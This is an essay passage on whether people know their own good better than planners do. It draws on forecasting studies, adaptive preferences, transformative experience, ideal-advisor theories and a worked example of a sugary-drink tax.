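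Sarah Conly accepts that people mostly set their own ends but argues that they are bad at choosing the means. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she defends outright bans, including one on cigarettes, when they help people get what they want in the long run and the benefits exceed the costs. Cigarettes are a good example because about two-thirds of American smokers tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they want to stop. If a ban would suit all of them and nobody else, *q* among smokers would be about 0.67 and *a* about 0.33.

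However, it is easy to tell a survey that you want to stop smoking, and some of the smokers who say so might want help but not a ban. Smokers also have ends besides a long life, such as calm or company at work, and a planner has to know how much these matter to them before concluding that they have chosen the wrong means. This is a good reason to doubt bans on things people value for many different reasons, but it is less persuasive for cigarettes, because so many smokers say they regret the habit. Conly's argument is weaker in the widow's case, because she hasn't said that she wants to live as long as possible.

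Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) argues that even if people usually know their own interests best, this doesn't justify a general ban on interfering for their own good. Hanna holds that if interfering would serve a person's best interests, that is a reason to interfere. In a particular case, someone else may know better and have good grounds for thinking so. For example, a neighbour who has watched a man lend money to the same brother four times and never get it back has good grounds to expect that he won't be repaid the fifth time.

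Mill's followers can reply that he was proposing a rule for societies, and that a rule allowing people to interfere whenever they know better would also encourage those who wrongly think they do. This is a serious worry about ministries and majorities, but societies deal with misuse in other areas by demanding evidence and allowing appeals. The possibility of misuse also gives the neighbour no reason to doubt what he has seen. The housing officer needs evidence about the widow herself to claim the same kind of knowledge, and the success of other tenants' moves is relevant but not enough.

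## How well people foresee what will be good for them

The neighbour who expects the brother not to repay a fifth loan is making a forecast, and so is the man who lends the money. Choices about one's own life also depend on forecasts, though mostly of feelings. To compare the two flats, the widow has to predict how she would feel after two years in the new one, with her friend across town. Psychologists and economists have tested such predictions by asking people how they expect to feel and comparing their answers with how they, or others in the same position, later feel.

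### Haybron's challenge to liberal optimism

In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron argues against what he calls liberal optimism, the assumption that people with freedom and resources will mostly choose well for themselves. He thinks this view depends on two further assumptions. The first, transparency, is that people can tell fairly easily what is good for them, which requires them to know how they are doing now. The second, aptitude, is that they have the psychological abilities to choose well when they can live more or less as they wish.

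Knowing how one's life is going and making good choices about it don't always go together. A man may know that his job makes him miserable and still turn down better ones out of fear. Another may not notice how tense his job makes him, but have the sense to leave when his friends tell him to.

Haybron doubts both assumptions. He gives a reason for doubting the first in a comment on psychologist Simine Vazire's National Humanities Center essay, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). He says diffuse moods such as stress and mild depression may be hard to detect by looking inward, so people often infer them from signs such as sleeping a lot or losing their temper. A spouse can see those signs too, and Haybron says he asks his wife when he wants to know how he is doing.

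Haybron's doubt about the second assumption concerns modern societies. According to *Live as you wish and ruin your life*, a 2014 master's thesis on the book, he thinks people are poorly adapted to places that offer a great many options, and so make serious mistakes in choosing among them. This isn't an argument for letting officials choose. Bates (2009), a reader who wants people to run their own lives, says in the blog post *liberal sobriety plus contextualism* that he had expected an attack on classical liberalism and was surprised to find Haybron's position fairly close to his own.

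### Forecasts of heartbreak and other losses

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, report six studies with more than a thousand participants. In each, they asked people how long an event would affect their feelings and measured how long it did. The events were the end of a romance, failure to get tenure, an election defeat, unflattering feedback about one's personality, rejection by an employer, and an account of a child's death. In all six, people expected to feel bad for longer than they did.

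In the first study, the researchers asked people who had never been through a break-up ("luckies") how happy they would be two months after one. They then compared these predictions with the happiness reported by people whose relationships had ended ("leftovers").

Gilbert and colleagues describe several possible causes of the error. People may imagine the wrong event, since "going blind" can mean a slow decline or a sudden accident. They may imagine their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. They may think only about the event and forget the rest of life, which psychologists call focalism. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine their team winning and forget that they will have deadlines at work and a car to repair.

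Gilbert and colleagues were most interested in a cause they call immune neglect. People are good at coping with a loss by finding reasons why the job wasn't worth having or the fiancé was never right for them. This works best when they don't notice themselves doing it, so they leave it out of their forecasts. Participants predicted equally lasting distress whether or not the circumstances made a setback easy to explain away. Coping is therefore a kind of tacit know-how, and people forecast worse because they don't know they have it.

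One weakness of the first study's comparison is that people whose relationships have ended may have been less attached to their partners than people whose relationships last, and so had less to get over. The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues raised a more general objection in 2012, which Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) discuss in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*. A woman asked how happy she would be in general two months after a break-up may instead answer how she would feel about the break-up. Her gloomy answer could be accurate, but it would look wrong beside other people's ratings of their general happiness. In a 2013 reply, Wilson and Gilbert defended the original finding.

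Even a real error in prediction doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If the widow overestimates both how much she would miss her friend and how much another cold winter would trouble her, she may still rank the two flats correctly. She picks the worse flat only if she overestimates one loss by enough more than the other to reverse the ranking.

### Forecasts five years ahead

Odermatt and Stutzer avoided Levine's problem by using a survey that asked about life in general, without tying the question to any event. Every year from 1991 to 2004, the German Socio-Economic Panel asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. The researchers compared the forecast people gave in their first interview after a major event with their actual satisfaction five years later. The figures below are average changes from people's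 own satisfaction more than three years before the event.

| Event | Satisfaction in the first year | Forecast for five years later | Satisfaction five years later | Error in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.37 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
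| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Newly widowed people expected to be about halfway back to their old level in five years, and on average they were all the way back. Odermatt and Stutzer measure the share of the adjustment that people failed to foresee as

α = (forecast − later satisfaction) / (present satisfaction − later satisfaction).

α is 0 for someone who foresees the whole recovery and 1 for someone who expects to keep feeling exactly as they do now. It was 0.50 for widowhood, 0.33 for unemployment and 0.56 for disability.

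New partners don't explain the error among widowed people, because those who were still widowed after five years had been just as pessimistic (−0.63). The error among unemployed people doesn't seem to arise because gloomy people were more likely to lose their jobs, since it was larger among those whose workplace had closed than among the unemployed in general (−0.49). The error for marriage was barely significant and shrank to about a third of its size when the researchers kept only people who had given both a forecast and a later rating. They found no reliable error for separation and divorce, so people who had just left a partner predicted their recovery about right on average.

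These people made their forecasts after the event, while their grief or happiness was fresh. Someone deciding whether to marry or move has to forecast earlier, with less to go on, and the survey can't show how well people do that. But the result for widowhood suggests that the widow might get used to living further from her friend sooner than she expects. She might not, since some people never recover even when the average person does, and moving away from a friend is different from losing a husband. At 81 she also has reason to care about how she feels in the meantime, because two miserable years could be a large part of the life she has left.

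People may get better at predicting with practice. In an exploratory analysis, Odermatt and Stutzer found that prediction errors tended to be smaller the second time someone married or lost a job. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that people need repeated feedback to develop reliable intuitions, but few people go through an event such as widowhood often enough to get that feedback.

### Letting a coin decide

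Researchers can't order people to leave their jobs or partners, so the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could toss a coin to decide. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analysed 22,511 tosses. In most cases heads meant making a change and tails meant carrying on as before. Among important decisions, the most common was whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), followed by whether to break up with a partner (1,686).

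Many people did what the coin told them. On important questions, those who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely than those who got tails to report that they had made the change. Since chance alone determined who got heads, Levitt could use the toss to estimate how the change affected people's happiness:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

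Six months later, the estimated gain in happiness was 2.15 points for important decisions. Levitt calls the scale seven-point in some places and ten-point in others, but the average rating was 7.06, which is possible only on a ten-point scale. His figures imply that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier than those who got tails. Dividing that difference by 0.112 gives the 2.15-point estimate, because it attributes the whole difference to the one person in nine whose decision the coin changed. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points. There was no clear effect after two months, and for minor decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, there was none at six months either.

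The method works only if the coin affected happiness solely by changing what people did. If tails also disappointed people who had been hoping for permission to leave, the estimate would be too high, and dividing by 0.112 would magnify the error about ninefold. The participants were also unusual, in that most had heard of the experiment through *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics franchise, and most were young, male and highly educated. Fewer than half returned the six-month survey. Levitt checked for bias by surveying friends and relatives whom some participants had named, and found no sign that happy people were more likely to reply after heads than after tails.

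If the result is right, people who were torn over a big decision were too reluctant to change. An outsider who knew nothing about them could have given them good advice ("if you really can't decide, do it"). But the result applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, so it doesn't cover the widow, who has said no and stuck to it. It also provides little evidence about moving house. After two months the coin had made almost no difference to whether people moved, and the six-month estimate of the effect of moving (3.2 points, with a standard error of 2.8) is too uncertain to be useful.

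Participants also had trouble predicting what they would do. Of those who had said they were certain to make a change but whose coin toss came up against it, fewer than half had made the change two months later.

### A stranger's report against one's own forecast

The most direct test of whether knowledge of one's own good is local compares a person's forecast with someone else's experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) reports two such experiments. In the first, female undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some read a short biography of the man and his tastes (Hinterthuer, *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*, *Scientific American* podcast). Others learned how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then went on the date and reported how much she had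 enjoyed it.

Women who knew only how an earlier woman had reacted to a man predicted their own enjoyment of meeting him more accurately than women who knew about the man himself. According to Time magazine, 33 women took part, but the published comparison covers 25, presumably because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier report to use. In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by a peer, and again those who knew how another student had reacted did better. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports an improvement of 30 to 60 per cent across the two experiments. Participants and independent judges had expected the opposite. Time reports that people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after seeing how poor those predictions were.

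Other people's reports of an experience are most useful when people react alike but predict their own reactions badly. Suppose that women's enjoyment of a date with a particular man typically differs from the average for that man by 10 points out of 100. If one woman uses another's rating as her forecast, she will typically be wrong by about 14 points (10 × √2), because both women differ from the average. If she uses the average rating of many women, she will typically be wrong by only 10. Her own forecast is better than the single rating only if its typical error is below 14 points, and better than the average rating only if its typical error is below 10.

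Five-minute dates between students at one university are a favourable case for predicting one person's experience from another's report. Rehousing is less favourable, since Paul's family and Ula had very different experiences of moving. If tenants' experiences typically differ from the average by 30 points, one tenant's report will typically differ from another's experience by 42 points. The officer could reduce the error by asking tenants who resemble the widow, for example people over 75 who moved away from a close friend.

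The Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) tells readers to ask a "total stranger", which goes beyond the evidence. The other person in these experiments was always a fellow undergraduate, whom Gilbert and colleagues call a neighbour in the same social network. A report from someone in the same community may be valuable partly because the two people are alike, and the experiments didn't test how well a report from someone outside it works.

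The result suggests that people are poor at predicting their reaction to something new by imagining it.

Knowing her own tastes and history helped each woman predict how much she would enjoy a date less than a single rating from a woman who had already met the man. This doesn't count against knowledge gained from experience, because the rating was useful only because the earlier woman had been on the date and could tell how much she had enjoyed it. The researchers also judged every forecast by the participant's own report afterwards, so they assumed that people know how much they enjoyed something.

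The women in the experiment were all making predictions about something new to them. A woman who had been seeing the man for a year might well have predicted her next evening with him better than any stranger could. The widow has that kind of experience with her staircase, but in judging the flat across town she is in the same position as the women who were given the biography.

### What friends see better

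Friends know less than a person does about what she feels, but more about how she comes across. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared people's descriptions of their own daily behaviour with descriptions by friends and relatives. They checked both against short sound clips, recorded at regular intervals by a device that participants wore for four days. Overall, the two sets of descriptions were about equally accurate. People were better judges of how much they argued, while their friends and relatives were better judges of how often they attended class.

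Vazire then tested a more specific theory that people know their inner traits best, while others are better judges of traits that everyone would like to have or avoid. She collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, their friends and some strangers, and compared them with behaviour in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, she had participants tell a stern experimenter what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and assistants counted signs of nerves on the video. People rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but their intelligence and creativity less accurately. There was no difference for talkativeness and assertiveness. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), strangers judged extraversion as well as friends did. Other researchers have since used computer models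 instead of friends.

Friends were biased and rated participants more favourably than the participants rated themselves, but those they rated most favourably still tended to score highest on the tests.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Vazire may overestimate how well people know themselves. Her participants described themselves before they gave the speech, and someone who has just called herself anxious may try less hard to hide her nerves. That would make her self-rating look more accurate than it was. He adds that anxiety is partly comparative, and most people may think they are more nervous than others about public speaking. Vazire agrees that others sometimes judge a person's inner traits better than the person does, especially unflattering ones such as insecurity, though usually only if they are very close to that person.

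In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire advises trusting what people say about how happy or pessimistic they tend to be, and what their friends say about whether they are selfish or charming. Her laboratory measures covered anxiety and self-esteem but not happiness, so the first part of this advice goes slightly beyond her results.

Personality is distinct from well-being, but people rely on beliefs about their own personality when they make plans. A woman may know that she longs to teach and feels calm in front of a class, yet misjudge how well she explains things. Her friends could warn her, but she might not listen. Vazire has found that a little feedback hardly changes how people see themselves. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova is less pessimistic, and describes learning from her students' evaluations that she was not as encouraging as she had believed.

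Haybron suggests that even a government could sometimes know people's personalities better than the people themselves do. If research showed that citizens were much more self-absorbed than they thought, officials would know this about the average citizen, who would deny it. But the officials wouldn't know which citizens were wrong about themselves.

### What remains of the four claims

The first part of the claim, that the person has the knowledge, is best supported for the life she is already living. The widow can say how she felt yesterday and whether she enjoys her friend's visits, and no study here gives an outsider a better way to find out. She may be less reliable about a low mood that has lasted for months, and she has no special knowledge of how she would feel in a flat she has never lived in.

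Whether the second part of the claim is true, that the knowledge differs between people, depends on the subject. Students reacted to the same speed date similarly enough that one student's reaction could be used to predict another's, but the officer can't learn from this how much the widow's afternoons matter to her.

None of these experiments tested whether people know more about their good than they can say, but they do show how much people can convey without explaining anything. The first woman on a speed date helped the next woman just by rating the man, without saying what she liked about him. A planner could collect such ratings too, so the fourth part, that the knowledge cannot reach a planner, doesn't hold for knowledge of this kind. But ratings from earlier tenants wouldn't show what the widow would be leaving behind.

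## Judgements shaped by deprivation or changed by experience

An earlier tenant's rating also depends on what he has learned to expect. A man who has lived for twenty years with mould on his bedroom wall may give nine out of ten to a flat that is merely cold. Even if he knows every fact about the flat, his sincere rating is poor evidence that living there is good for him.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* to discuss adaptive preferences, which people lower or bend to fit poor options. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people do this unconsciously, and it relieves the pain of wanting something they can't have. The fox is therefore sincere when he says he doesn't want the grapes.

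Elster made two objections to utilitarians who want to satisfy people's desires. The first is that if desires adapt without limit, people will end up satisfied whatever a government does, so the theory gives the government no guidance. The second is that the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, would have been better off with them. Someone who counts only informed desires can agree, because the fox's belief is false. It is harder to say what is wrong if he has simply stopped wanting grapes.

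The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people deprived for a long time may report contentment because they have stopped hoping for more. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women she met in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water and electricity, and protected their food from flies. Asked what had changed most, they said, "We are cleaner now." Because the programme made the women more discontented, a satisfaction survey might have recorded it as a failure.

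Among other things, these women had lacked information about causes, such as what dirty water does to people. Nussbaum's other example, Jayamma, didn't lack information. She worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children. Nussbaum says Jayamma didn't see this as wrong. But Jayamma also knew she couldn't change it, and people often keep quiet about things they can't change, even when they know very well how those things harm them.

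Nussbaum rejects the view that all existing preferences should count equally in politics, because it implies that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are. She also rejects the opposite view, that people's wants are irrelevant to what is good, because it ignores their experience. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to go back. So she relies partly on what the women said later to argue against trusting their earlier contentment.

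### Bargains that look like sour grapes

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks outsiders often see poor judgement in people who are making sensible bargains. In *Adaptive preferences and women's empowerment* (2011), she uses "adaptive preferences" to mean deprived people's preferences that perpetuate their deprivation. This definition is broader than Elster's, since someone can have such a preference without having lowered her hopes.

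*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who, unable to feed her daughter, concludes that the girl will survive only by marrying a man with money. Khader classes such choices as forced trade-offs. The paper argues that they aren't adaptive preferences, because that term should refer to a person's psychological traits. That seems right if an adaptive preference is one that poor options have distorted, since this mother may still want everything for her daughter that a richer mother would. An official who tried to correct her values wouldn't help her, because what she lacks is food. She may also know much better than he does what would happen if she refused the marriage.

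In less extreme cases, too, outsiders can misjudge what people lack. In *Some Thoughts About Women's Empowerment*, Khader (2018) describes charity advertisements that invite readers to buy a poor woman a goat, or jute for making baskets. She asks why so many people find it obvious that earning an independent income empowers women.

One way to tell a bargain from an adaptive preference is to ask the person whether she would choose differently if she could keep everything her present choice gets her. Someone who has made a bargain will usually say yes, as the mother would if she could feed her daughter without the marriage. Someone who says no may have an adaptive preference, or may just like what she has. To find out which, someone has to give her the missing option, let her live with it for a while and leave her free to go back. If she keeps it, her earlier preference was probably adaptive,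 like that of the fox who says he doesn't want the grapes but eats them once someone lowers the branch.

Khader discusses women who have received microfinance (small loans to help poor people start a business) and still prefer a subordinate position at home. According to *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women*, she calls this the "self-subordination social recognition paradox". The name suggests that a woman may gain respect by deferring to others. The lender could ask her whether she would still defer if her neighbours respected her just as much for running a business. If she says no, she defers to gain respect, and the lender was wrong to think that she lacked only money.

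If she says yes, she would need to spend time among people who do respect women for trading. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos with an organisation of self-employed women. Datania said that women who watched others like themselves do something new gained the confidence to try it. If the borrower spent a year in such a group and then chose to run her own business, her earlier preference was probably adaptive. But a lender can't make her neighbours respect her, so he may have only her answer to a hypothetical question. People often predict their own reactions badly. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women* also argues that some borrowers fit neither Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences nor the philosopher Harriet Baber's account of rational choice under constraint, and that their need for recognition explains more. A woman might also knowingly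 accept a compromise at first and, after thirty years, forget that she had wanted anything else.

The test is easier to use on the widow. If she says she doesn't mind the cold, the officer can repair her boiler and see whether she leaves it off. She would keep her staircase and her friend either way, so her choice would depend almost entirely on whether she wants the warmth.

### Choices that change the chooser

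Living with a new option can also change what a person wants, so her decision to keep it may show only that she has changed. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) opens with Dracula offering the reader a single chance to become a vampire. His minions think the reader should obviously accept. But they are already vampires, and they may like the life only because it changed them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul set out the problem in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that the experiences she has in mind teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also change their central preferences or aims. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably only teaches people what it is like, but Paul thinks having a child does both. The change needn't be for the better.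 War makes some people kinder and others more callous, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025).

Paul's argument starts from the standard way of choosing under uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50 on average. For someone deciding whether to have a first child, the argument runs as follows:

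1. How good parenthood would be for her depends largely on what it would be like for her.
2. She can't know what it would be like until she is a parent.
3. So she has no value to put into the calculation.
4. Even if she had one, parenthood might change her preferences, and she would still have to decide whether to judge by her present preferences or her later ones.

If Paul is right, people can't make this choice rationally by imagining each future and picking the one they prefer, though they often try to.

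Several philosophers reply that people know more beforehand than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone may have helped to raise a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin adds that parents tend to be short of sleep and money, and that many childless people know what both are like. Paul answers Harman that someone with enough similar experience has already been transformed, so parenthood wouldn't be transformative for her. This answer preserves the second step but leaves open how many prospective parents are in the position Paul describes.

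Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply differently. They imagine a mystery box that gives a good experience to everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe it. Looking would be reasonable. The example shows that someone can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like, so the third step doesn't follow from the second. Parents are less unanimous than people who have looked in the box, but a prospective parent could still use statistics about how parents feel.

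Sarah Moss points out a difficulty with such statistics. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't assume that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding birth miraculous. There may be nobody who knows which traits affect how people experience parenthood, so a prospective parent can't be sure that the general figure applies to her. She has good reason not to treat the figure as exact, but it is still better evidence than imagining the experience.

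Paul answers that people should make such choices authentically, by values they have assigned themselves, which other people's ratings can't supply. This may be a good reason for a woman not to let a survey determine whether she has children, but it doesn't show that she can't learn from it how likely she is to be glad she had them. The Templeton Foundation describes a study in which Paul and a colleague are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, to see whether they feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned any other way. Even if most do, they might still have been able to predict whether parenthood would be good for them.

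Testimony is less help with changing preferences. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people gather evidence about how an experience tends to change preferences, and then combine the preferences of their past, present and future selves, giving a weight to each. In a simplified example, a woman now rates life with a child at 4 out of 10 and life without one at 7. If she had a child, she would come to rate life with the child at 9. If her present preferences get a weight of *w* and her later ones a weight of 1 − *w*, then

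value of having a child = 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*.

If she doesn't have a child, her preferences stay the same and the value is 7. Having a child therefore scores higher only if *w* is below 0.4. She might learn from a survey of parents to expect the 9, but she can't learn from it what *w* should be. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future self like somebody else, and that a 9 given after such a change may not mean what it would have meant before.

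### A perfectly informed advisor

Perhaps someone who knew everything about both lives could say which was better. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton uses this idea to explain what a person's good is. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his aims. He calls the result A+. On his account, something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing A+ were about to take A's place. What A+ wants for himself doesn't matter, since A may badly need things that A+ has no use for, such as more information.

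Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, would want him to want clear fluids. Railton adds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus approves of them, and that they would be good for him even if nobody knew it.

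But Lonnie was wrong only about the means. He wanted to settle his stomach, and any pharmacist could have told him how. Choosing between two lives is harder, and Railton acknowledges some of the difficulties. Giving someone all that information might change the wants it was supposed to reveal, and the result might depend on the order in which they learned it.

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author, summarises his objections. A person's outlook changes with age, so her ideal advisor at 30 may disagree with her ideal advisor at 70. Some lives may be impossible to assess without living them, and living one may prevent the advisor from living the next with an open mind. An advisor who had spent forty years as a soldier couldn't then experience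 a monk's life as the monk does. If he forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, he would judge them from an outlook he didn't have while living them. Sobel also worried that an advisor used to perfection might think an ordinary person better off dead.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, discusses her example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life requires sensibilities that the other would stifle. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own from which to prefer either. Rosati also says that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed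 with it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's motivations include her ideals, so the kind of person she hopes to become matters as well as what she wants now.

Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that such an advisor is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to full information, and that Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing. Sobel himself later defended giving weight to informed desires in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), on the grounds that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. Someone who has never wanted pineapple may love it when she tries it. But she can taste pineapple without becoming a different person, so this defence doesn't remove the difficulty of comparing whole lives.

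Another reply is that nobody needs a perfect judge. In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's article, one commenter says he can tell that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by baboons. Another commenter suggests that some lives may not be comparable, and that a theory of well-being needn't rank every pair. Both points seem sensible, but a prospective parent may face a pair of lives that the theory can't rank.

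The LessWrong post proposes a parliament in which versions of a person from different times and possible lives vote and bargain. It is meant to help an AI system estimate what people would want if they knew more, an idea that comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An approximate answer might be enough for that purpose, but somebody still has to decide how many seats each version gets, which is much like choosing *w*. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it, since a heroin addict may think heroin is a great idea. His doubt is easy to accept about heroin, but it is far less obvious whether being a parent improves or distorts people's judgement of parenthood.

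*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* avoids the need for a single viewpoint by judging a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, not by how she would have felt about it from some other life. The woman in the example would then compare her 9 as a parent with her 7 as a childless person, and have the child. But the women in Andhra Pradesh had no complaints while they were malnourished, so on this account their lives were going better than Nussbaum thinks.

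### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek assumed that other people already have the knowledge a planner lacks. But sometimes nobody yet knows what would be good for a person, as with Lonnie before someone works out that he is dehydrated. Nobody knows how the widow would take to life across town either, though after a few months' trial she would probably be the first to know.

A trial might not settle everything. After two years she might love the quiet and hardly think about her old staircase, though today she would be appalled to become that person. She could learn from better data how likely this change is, but not whether to judge the move by what she cares about now or by what she would care about then. If no standpoint is the right one, there may be nothing more for anyone to know.

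## What a policymaker would need to know to improve people's choices

Most choices change people less than having a child or moving house at 81 might. Buying a can of cola hardly changes the buyer, so helping people choose drinks well may seem an easier task for a policymaker. In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler gave the name libertarian paternalism to the idea behind their nudges, that governments and employers can steer people towards better options while leaving them free to refuse. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension plan automatically and let anyone opt out.

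In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Older paternalists thought heavy drinking was bad whatever the drinker wanted, whereas a libertarian paternalist tries to help a drinker who falls short of his own standards. But what he actually drinks doesn't show what those standards are. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, report that Thaler and Sunstein count a choice as inferior if the person would have chosen differently with all the facts, perfect reasoning and enough willpower. Behavioural economists often call what a person would choose under those conditions her true preferences.

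The two economists accept that people make mistakes. They argue that a policymaker who tries to correct the mistakes is in much the same position as Hayek's central planner. She may know from experiments that people tend to be impatient, but not how impatient a particular buyer is or what he already does about it. Rizzo and Whitman (2019), in *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, list seven things she would need to know:

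1. True preferences: what people would choose if they were free of error.
2. Extent of bias: how far their actual choices depart from this.
3. Self-correction: what they, their friends and their families already do about it.
4. Effects on self-control: whether they would make less effort once a policy was helping them.
5. Counteracting behaviour: what else they would change in response.
6. Interacting biases: whether one error offsets another or makes it worse.
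7. Variety: how much people differ in all these respects.

### A tax on sugary drinks

*Designing a just soda tax* names Belgium, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Portugal and India among the countries that have taxed sugary drinks since 2016. Critics call such taxes paternalistic and say they fall hardest on the poor. One argument for them is that they protect buyers from present bias, the tendency to give the present too much weight relative to the future.

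Suppose each drink does its buyer $1.00 worth of harm in later life, and she counts only 0.7 of that harm when she is thirsty. She should buy a drink only if her enjoyment is worth at least $1.00 more than the shop's price, but she buys whenever it is worth $0.70 more. The right tax equals the part of the harm that she ignores:

(1 − 0.7) × $1.00 = $0.30.

A drink then has to be worth $0.70 + $0.30 = $1.00 to her, which is correct. But everyone else pays the same tax.

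| Buyer | Enjoyment needed without the tax | Enjoyment needed with the tax | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts 0.7 of the harm | $0.70 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Counts 0.5 of the harm | $0.50 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Has no bias | $1.00 | $1.30 | $1.00 |
| Counts 0.7 but has a private rule | $1.00 | $1.30 | $1.00 |

The buyer with no bias was already choosing correctly. The tax leads her to give up a drink worth $1.20 to her, which leaves her $0.20 worse off, and she pays $0.30 more for any drink she still buys. The buyer with the private rule is impatient, but she allows herself cola only on days when she really wants one. In this example her rule exactly offsets her impatience, so the tax overcorrects her.

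To set one tax for everybody, a policymaker has to weigh these effects against each other. Suppose that a share *s* of buyers count 0.7 of the harm and the rest choose correctly, that drinks of every value are equally common, and that the government hands the revenue back to buyers. If a dollar's benefit counts the same for everyone, a tax of *t* dollars has a total effect proportional to

0.30*st* − *t*²/2.

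The net benefit of a tax *t* is greatest when *t* = 0.30*s*, where *s* is the share of buyers who are biased. If half of buyers are biased, the best tax is $0.15, and a tax of $0.30 does as much harm as good.

In this example, a policymaker who knows the average bias can do some good without knowing everything on the list, although Rizzo and Whitman say that the average isn't enough. A small tax stops impatient people from buying drinks they would be clearly better off without, while unbiased people give up only drinks they barely wanted.

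The result depends on everyone's mistakes running in the same direction. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 15 per cent of people were too impatient about healthy eating and 7 per cent gave the future too much weight. (For money, the figures were 29 and 37 per cent.) If the impatient eaters underestimated the harm by $0.30 and the 7 per cent overestimated it by the same amount, the best tax would be 0.30 × (0.15 − 0.07) = $0.024.

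The best tax also depends heavily on the size of the bias. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin simulated a tax on an unhealthy snack when half the population had no bias. The best tax was 5.15 per cent if the other half weighted later effects at 0.99 of their full value, and 63.71 per cent if they weighted them at 0.90. Economists' estimates of impatience vary by far more than the difference between those two weights. In an early study by Thaler, people discounted the future at a yearly rate of 345 per cent when they had to wait a month, but 19 per cent when they had to wait ten years.

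### Responses that change the right tax

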